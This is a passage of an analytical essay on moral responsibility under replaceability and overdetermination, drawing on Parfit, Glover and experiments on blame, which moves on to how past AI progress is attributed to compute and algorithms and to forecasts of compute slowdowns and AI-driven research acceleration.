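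Suppose three companies release similar systems in the same month, and each system would have been enough to cause the same harm. The smallest group that could have prevented the harm consists of all three companies, so they caused it together. The modified Halpern–Pearl definition gives the same result for the tenfold row of the three-factor example, where no single factor is a cause but the three together are. Parfit adds the moral claim that each member of the group may have acted wrongly, even though none could have prevented the harm alone. Courts reach a similar result when they hold that each of two merged fires caused the damage.

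It is less clear how Parfit's rule applies when one company releases a harmful system and its rivals then abandon theirs, because the rivals have not harmed anyone. But the excuse that someone else would have done it is weaker in this case, because the company preempted its rivals, as Suzy's throw preempted Billy's, and so caused the harm by itself.

### How people judge contributors who made no difference

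Psychologists have tested whether people excuse those whose actions did not change the outcome. Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2013) review several of these experiments in *Attributing Responsibility*, and the results support neither a full excuse nor full blame.

In one experiment, participants briefly saw a complicated figure and had to count its triangles, each playing in a team with three virtual players. Under one set of rules, the team won if anyone got the exact number, so if two players were right, neither was needed. Under another, the team lost if anyone was badly wrong, so if two players were, either bad count alone would have caused the loss. Participants rated a redundant player as less responsible than one who had decided the result alone, but still partly responsible. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, which would give each of two redundant winners a half, predicted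 the ratings better than the but-for test did.

In a later game, a team won only if players C and D both succeeded, along with at least one of A and B. When all four failed, that measure gave them equal responsibility, but participants blamed C and D more. One explanation is that people also consider how much the team was relying on each player beforehand. By that standard, the only company that could supply some safeguard would get more blame for a failure than one of several that could.

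Another experiment is closer to the case of a developer who thinks the outcome is already settled. Three athletes performed in turn, each scoring up to 10 points, and the team needed 15 points to qualify. If the first two scored less than 5 combined, the third could not save the team. Even then, participants blamed the third athlete more for a poor performance than for a good one. They reduced the blame when the result was already certain, but only if they had been told that the athletes knew their teammates' scores.

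People therefore seem readier to excuse someone who knew that nothing depended on their performance than someone for whom this merely turned out to be true. AI developers rarely know that their work will make no difference. They have to guess what their rivals can do, and it is in their interest to guess that the rivals are close behind.

Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, tested replaceability directly. Participants read about a village where building a ship takes one carpenter, one blacksmith and one tailor. The ship always got built, and all three workers contributed equally, but the number of other villagers who could have done each job varied from none to three. If potential replacement *i* would have been available with probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, the chance that at least one could have stepped in is

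1 − (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − *p<sub>n</sub>*)

With three possible replacements who are each available half the time, the chance that at least one is available is 87.5%. Participants gave less responsibility to workers who were easier to replace, and the first possible replacement reduced the rating more than the second or third did. In the model that Wu and Gerstenberg fitted to their first experiment, the average responsibility rating is about 88 out of 100 for a worker nobody could have replaced and about 60, roughly two-thirds as much, for a worker somebody certainly would have replaced.

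Not everyone took replacements into account. For 18 of the 50 participants who judged people, a model that ignored replacements fitted better, and one participant explained that the ship needed all three trades however many people were available. The other half of the participants judged gears in a machine instead of villagers, with similar results. Wu and Gerstenberg later said in *Corrigendum to ‘If not me, then who?’* that they had not randomly assigned participants to the two versions. This weakens comparisons between people and gears, but not the main finding, because each participant rated contributors with different numbers of replacements.

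All the outcomes in these experiments were good. Wu and Gerstenberg expect a similar pattern for bad ones, and they cite a 2013 experiment by Armin Falk and Nora Szech in which participants could accept money in return for the death of a mouse. More accepted when they traded in a market than when they decided alone. Traders in a market can tell themselves that someone else will make the deal, although markets differ from individual decisions in other ways too. If this excuse explains the difference, it makes people readier to do harm as well as reducing blame afterwards.

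*Responsibility for influencing others* (Hu, Gerstenberg and Wu, 2026) reports three experiments in which participants assigned more responsibility to group members who could influence others, and more still if those members knew they could. If a company leads its rivals into a race, people would probably not accept the rivals' decision to join as much of an excuse.

These experiments show how people judge responsibility, and those judgments could be mistaken. But the moral premise is usually persuasive because it seems like common sense, and in the experiments people treat replaceability as a partial excuse at most.

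### Replaceability and the choice of what to do

Replaceability is a poor excuse, but it matters a great deal when people decide what to do. *Counterfactual value* (Nixon, 2019) gives the example of someone who becomes a doctor to help patients. Medical schools have limited places, so a student who gets in takes the place of whoever just missed out rather than adding to the number of doctors. The student's effect is therefore much smaller than the total good a doctor does. It consists of any difference between the two as doctors, plus the difference between what each would have done instead.

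Parfit makes the same point with a rescue. A hundred miners are trapped, and it takes four people to raise the lift that can save them. Three are already going, and another person will join them if you don't. You could instead go elsewhere and save ten other people by yourself. If you counted your share of the rescue, you would credit yourself with 25 lives for helping the miners and only 10 for going elsewhere. But 110 people survive if you go elsewhere and only 100 if you help the miners, so the fact that someone else will take your place is an excellent reason to go elsewhere.

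The same applies to a foundation whose grant would only duplicate another's. But replaceable work can still be useful. *counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a lawyer who took about ten minutes to answer a question that would have taken other staff hours or days. The other staff would have found the answer eventually, but the lawyer freed them to do something else.

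Replaceability matters a lot in Parfit's rescue example and little in his shooting example. These judgments don't conflict, because the rescuer is deciding where help will do the most good, while in the shooting we are judging people for a death they have already caused. If a developer's rivals would build the same system as soon and as carefully, stopping might achieve nothing, and the developer might do more good by staying in business and working on safety. It would still be responsible for the system it built, including for testing it, warning people about it and compensating anyone it hurt.

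Glover discusses an example of Bernard Williams's which shows that someone can be responsible for a death without having acted wrongly. Soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives, but offer to let nineteen go if a visiting foreigner shoots one. Glover is inclined to think the foreigner should accept, and has doubts about what he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, that evil may come into the world but not through me. A foreigner who accepts may have done the right thing, but has still killed someone, and the fact that a soldier would otherwise have shot that captive hardly removes the foreigner's responsibility for the death.

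Glover also separates judging acts from judging people. We can admire someone who refuses to shoot because they can't bring themselves to do it, and still think the refusal was a mistake. Conversely, an engineer might be right to join a dangerous project because the likely replacement is reckless, but deserve little admiration if they did it for the salary.

### Praise for replaceable researchers

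If being replaceable removed blame, it would also remove credit. A company that denies blame for an accident on the grounds that a rival would have caused it can't also take credit for a medicine that the same rival would have discovered.

Some people accept that conclusion about credit. In *Leading The Parade*, a post on the forum LessWrong, johnswentworth (2024) compares many famous scientists to the person leading a marching band. If the leader wandered into a side street, the band would be confused for a moment and then continue along the planned route. In its main example, the post argues that neither Newton nor Leibniz mattered much to the arrival of calculus, and that someone else would probably have invented it soon even if both had worked on something else.

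Without Newton, Leibniz would still have invented calculus, but it is much harder to say what would have happened without either of them. Readers of the post objected that perhaps only a handful of people alive at the time could have invented it. In Price's apple-picking model, two men reaching for the same apple is no evidence about whether a third did, because every apple is equally easy to reach. Real discoveries differ in difficulty, so two discoverers are some evidence that others could have made the discovery, but weaker evidence than the post suggests.

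The post contrasts calculus with information theory, which Claude Shannon published in 1948. Harry Nyquist and Ralph Hartley had laid the foundations about 20 years earlier, and no important new data, tool or demand had appeared since. Yet nobody else had made much progress towards Shannon's central ideas, so the post concludes that the world would probably have waited decades for them without him. It is sensible to look for such gaps, but we can't infer from a 20-year gap how much longer the discovery would have taken without Shannon. Alan Turing was already measuring the weight of evidence on a logarithmic scale, which is close to one of Shannon's ideas, though far from the whole theory.

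*Leading The Parade* proposes listing many discoveries and estimating how long each would have been delayed without its discoverer. This would be better than sorting scientists into those who mattered and those who didn't, but it would need careful historical work, because general arguments about multiple discovery are too easy to apply. When johnswentworth asked GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, about particular discoveries, almost every answer was that others would have made the discovery, usually for the same generic reason.

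How much a list of independent discoveries should affect our praise depends on what the praise is for. Someone who wants to copy the management of Bell Labs should care whether it led to discoveries that nobody else was about to make. If other laboratories would have had most of the same results a year later, the fame of Bell Labs is weak evidence that its methods were unusually good. But someone who admires Newton's ability has no reason to admire it less because Leibniz also invented calculus, since that didn't make inventing it any easier for Newton.

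## Using attributions of past progress in forecasts

Ho and colleagues' 2024 study of language models implies that compute supplied 58% of the growth in effective compute between 2014 and 2023, and algorithms the other 42%. These shares depend on how much each input grew as well as on how much effect a given increase had. A tenfold rise in either input has the same effect on effective compute, and compute gets the larger share only because it grew more. Its 58% share therefore doesn't show that progress would be 58% slower if compute stopped growing.

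A forecast needs the marginal effect, which is the effect of a further change in an input from its present level. Economists often express this as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. In this example both elasticities are 1, whatever the shares.

A forecaster also needs to know whether an input can keep growing, and what people could use instead. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites a projection that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Developers have a substitute for human writing in mathematics and programming, where models can generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. This is harder in biology, where checking an attempt may take a slow and expensive experiment.

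Changing one input usually changes others too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* handles this by multiplying the elasticities along each chain of effects and then adding the results. Suppose 1% more compute raises effective compute by 1% directly, and also allows experiments that make algorithms 0.5% more efficient. The total effect of the added compute is 1.5%, but an attribution of past progress that treats algorithms as a separate input would credit the extra 0.5% to algorithms.

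### If compute stopped growing

Two models can agree about the past and still disagree about what would happen if compute stopped growing. In the first, capability equals algorithmic quality times compute, and algorithms improve over time regardless of compute. In the second, an extreme case from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, capability equals compute times the smaller of algorithmic quality and compute, so better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to exploit them. Suppose algorithmic quality and compute both start at 1 and grow tenfold in each period. The two models then give the same capability in every period. If compute stops growing while algorithms keep improving, capability still grows tenfold per period in the first model but stays constant in the second.

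| | Compute | Algorithms | Capability, first model | Capability, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After one period | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| After two periods, compute still growing | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| After two periods, compute halted after the first | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |

Fitting the first model to the top three rows would give compute and algorithms half the credit each, which implies that progress would continue at half speed without more compute. Under the second model, progress would stop without more compute.

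The experiments with LSTMs and transformers suggest that the truth is between the two models. They imply that algorithms improved about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, so progress at small scale was less than half as fast in logarithmic terms. There is also some evidence against the extreme form of the second model. Epoch AI noted in its February 2026 review that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data.

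Researchers would also adapt to a halt in compute growth. They may have developed algorithms that suit large training runs only because they expected compute to keep growing. After a halt, they might favour ones that suit small runs. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* points out that a scale-dependent innovation can look unimpressive in a small experiment, so researchers without much compute might overlook it.

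The choice of model matters at least as much as the uncertainty about past shares. If compute stopped growing, the growth of effective compute in the first model would fall by 29% to 70% on a logarithmic scale. That range reflects the current uncertainty about how fast software improves. In the second model, progress would eventually stop.

### Time horizons under a compute slowdown

A slowdown in compute growth is more likely than a complete halt. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how a slowdown would affect time horizon, a measure from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a person. At 50% reliability, the longest horizon of any model doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025,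 while compute also grew exponentially.

Their model assumes that the time horizon depends on training compute and algorithms, and that algorithms improve only through experiments, which need compute. If compute grows steadily, algorithms settle into a rate of improvement proportional to it, which gives

growth rate of time horizon = γ × (1 + ρ) × growth rate of compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same, and ρ is the growth in algorithmic efficiency per unit of growth in experimental compute. If both are constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

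As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the algorithms are nearly the same. The horizon rose with compute in a roughly straight line on logarithmic scales. The slope was similar in both families, with γ at about 0.45. They don't consider this decisive, because the line levels off slightly at the top and other theories would predict the same pattern.

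The forecast uses OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028, and assumes that growth stays at its 2029–30 rate after 2030. The results are compared with a continuation of the 2018–2025 trend.

| Milestone | Assumption about γ | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| One-month tasks at 50% reliability | Constant | 2029 to 2033 |
| One-month tasks at 80% reliability | Constant | 7 years |
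| One-week tasks at 50% reliability | Constant | 2 years |
| One-week tasks at 50% reliability | Falls as compute grows | 7 years |

A slowdown delays harder milestones by longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after it begins. If the doubling time rose from 7 to 14 months, a milestone four doublings away would arrive 28 months late, and one eight doublings away would arrive 56 months late.

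Forecasts also depend on a separate assumption about whether anything can substitute for compute. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) also predicts that limits on compute will slow the growth of time horizons, but that more investment in algorithms would partly compensate. In the main model of Whitfill and colleagues, research depends on compute alone, so this can't happen. When they added a growing number of human researchers, halving compute growth still cut the growth of the horizon by about 45%, so the researchers made up for little of the lost compute.

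The forecast's starting point is out of date. Chan and colleagues estimate that the horizon has doubled about every three months since 2024, and they tentatively extrapolate to tasks that take several months by mid-2028. The dates of 2029 and 2033 may therefore both be too late. Compute may still limit progress, but its growth rate would also have had to more than double for the horizon's growth to have stayed proportional to compute growth.

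The effect of a slowdown also depends on what we measure. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares developers who keep increasing their spending on compute with developers who hold it fixed but still benefit from better chips and algorithms. On any measure with a maximum, such as the percentage of a fixed set of tasks that a model completes, the gap between them eventually disappears. On a measure without a maximum, such as the length of task a model can complete, the gap may last or keep growing. The paper estimates that halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute. A developer with a ninetieth of its rival's effective compute might therefore score 98% when the rival scores 99%, and later 99.8% when the rival scores 99.9%. The gap in scores shrinks from 1 percentage point to 0.1, but the model trained with less compute still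 makes twice as many mistakes.

### Could software progress accelerate on its own?

If AI systems do all the research, progress might speed up even with a fixed stock of chips, because doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Whether progress speeds up depends largely on the returns to research effort, *r*, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If *r* is above 1, the extra researchers more than make up for new ideas becoming harder to find, and each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before.

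Chan and colleagues report central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, they calculate that each doubling would take about 76% as long as the last, so progress would be ten times faster after about a year and a half. They acknowledge that the estimates are uncertain, and in two of the three fields the 90% interval extends below 1.

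A more basic problem is that the estimates come from years when compute was also growing fast, so some of the gains attributed to research may have come from scale. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from a research group that thinks such an acceleration is likely, concedes that algorithms might improve only half as fast if training compute stayed constant. That would halve *r*, lowering the central estimates to between 0.6 and 0.95, and progress would gradually slow down.

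A correction in the other direction could be about as large. Some estimates of *r* assume software improves threefold a year, while Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold. Since *r* is a ratio of growth rates, using the tenfold figure would roughly double it and cancel the halving. Anson Ho, who wrote the review, still leans against a dramatic acceleration because he expects compute to be a strong bottleneck, but he doesn't rule one out.

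Compute may also limit the research itself, an objection that Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls one of the strongest. A million AI researchers might achieve little if they had to wait for the same chips to test their ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu used data on how four AI companies divided their spending between researchers and compute from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two. This elasticity is above 1 if one input can readily replace the other and close to 0 if each is nearly useless without more of the other.

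The study estimated the elasticity of substitution between research compute and researchers at 2.58 when it measured compute in FLOP, and at −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when it used the number of experiments near the size of the largest models. Measured in FLOP, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought far more of it per researcher, which suggests that compute can substitute for researchers. But the largest models grew so fast that each full-size experiment became more expensive, and companies kept paying for them, which suggests that researchers can't do without them. The study has only 27 observations and assumes that research compute was always a third of training compute, so it can't show which measure is right.

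*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates how close today's systems are to this kind of acceleration. Using Epoch AI's combined capability index, it calculates that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point raised research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. If Anthropic's engineers went from no benefit to the fourfold gain they reported in a survey over that period, each point raised their productivity by about 9%, and the survey probably exaggerates the gain.

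However, 9% is an average over the whole period, and the forecast depends on the value of the next point. If the entire fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have been worth about 19%. The paper says the return is probably rising, so its result is better evidence about the recent past than about next year.

Better data raises a similar difficulty. Much of the past improvement came from selecting good human writing and paying experts for demonstrations, and developers can't repeat that once AI is better than the experts. Forethought replies that this would lengthen every doubling by about the same factor, so each would still be shorter than the last. The reply depends on that factor staying constant. If each doubling would otherwise take 76% as long as the one before, acceleration stops once the factor grows by about a third with every doubling.

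We lack a good measurement of how fast frontier software improves when compute stays fixed, so neither side can settle the argument with historical data. A company could learn a lot by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of compute and labour, though the experiment would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

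### Calling a future outcome overdetermined

People sometimes say that an advance is overdetermined when they mean that it is almost certain, because there are several ways to reach it. This is a forecast, and it depends on how the routes are related. If three routes each have a 60% chance of success and are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4) = 93.6%

Now suppose that all three routes depend on one thing, such as a continuing supply of advanced chips. Each route still has a 60% chance overall in every row of this table.

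| Chance that the shared requirement holds | Each route's chance if it holds | Chance that at least one route succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| No shared requirement | 60% | 93.6% |
| 90% | 67% | 86.7% |
| 75% | 80% | 74.4% |
| 60% | 100% | 60% |

Finding more routes helps very little if they all have the same weakness. A fourth route with that weakness would raise the chance of success only from 74.4% to 74.9%, whereas a fourth independent route would raise it from 93.6% to 97.4%. Routes can also compensate for each other. For example, if money and staff move to the other routes when one fails, the chance of success may be higher than independence implies.

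To find shared requirements, we can apply the but-for test to what each route needs, listing those needs and imagining the removal of one at a time. Larger training runs, better algorithms and better data can each make AI more capable, but all three need chips and electricity, because researchers test algorithms by running experiments and models use compute to generate training data. They also share a source of money, since AI companies fund most of their spending with outside investment instead of revenue. Whitfill and colleagues note that, for this reason, a slowdown in compute could easily coincide with a slowdown in hiring.

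Local politics is another shared risk. Opposition from residents stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

Counting the routes to an advance after it has happened makes the advance look more certain than it was. In the 75% row, a forecaster should have given the advance a 74.4% chance. As with two teams that use the same AI model, one route's success shows that the shared requirement held, which raises the chance that at least one of the other routes would have succeeded to 96%. A historian can correctly say that the advance would very probably have happened without the winning route, but this doesn't mean that the advance was 96% likely beforehand, or that the next advance is.

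Retrospective determinism, a term from the philosopher Henri Bergson, is the mistaken belief that because something happened in certain circumstances, it was bound to happen in them. For example, apartheid fell, but without protest inside South Africa and pressure from abroad it might have lasted longer or ended differently. In hindsight, people also remember the rivals who nearly made a discovery and forget the promising approaches that led nowhere, just as lists of multiple discoveries leave out whatever nobody discovered. The best protection against these errors is to write down the possible routes to an advance and their chances of success beforehand, and later to count the failures as well as the successes.

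### What to record with a forecast

A forecast about the effect of an input is hard to check if it gives only a date. The time-horizon forecast is a good model because readers can work out most of what they need to check it.

| What to record | Example from the time-horizon forecast |
|---|---|
| Outcome and date | AI completes one-month software tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 |
| Counterfactual scenario | Compute keeps growing at its 2018–2025 rate, and the date is 2029 |
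| Assumed substitutes | None in the main model; a growing research staff in one variant |
| Range across methods | A delay of two or seven years for one-week tasks, depending on whether extra compute becomes less useful |

The range should also cover other ways of attributing past progress, not just variants of one model. It should include a case in which algorithms improve over time regardless of compute, which would shorten the delays, and one in which AI research accelerates on its own, which could remove them.

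Recording the reasons for a forecast also makes it easier to revise. In a METR survey from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median for forecasters with strong track records was 8%. Someone who chose 20% because they expected a boom in chip production should lower it if the boom doesn't come, but someone who chose it because they expected AI to automate research may have no reason to change it.
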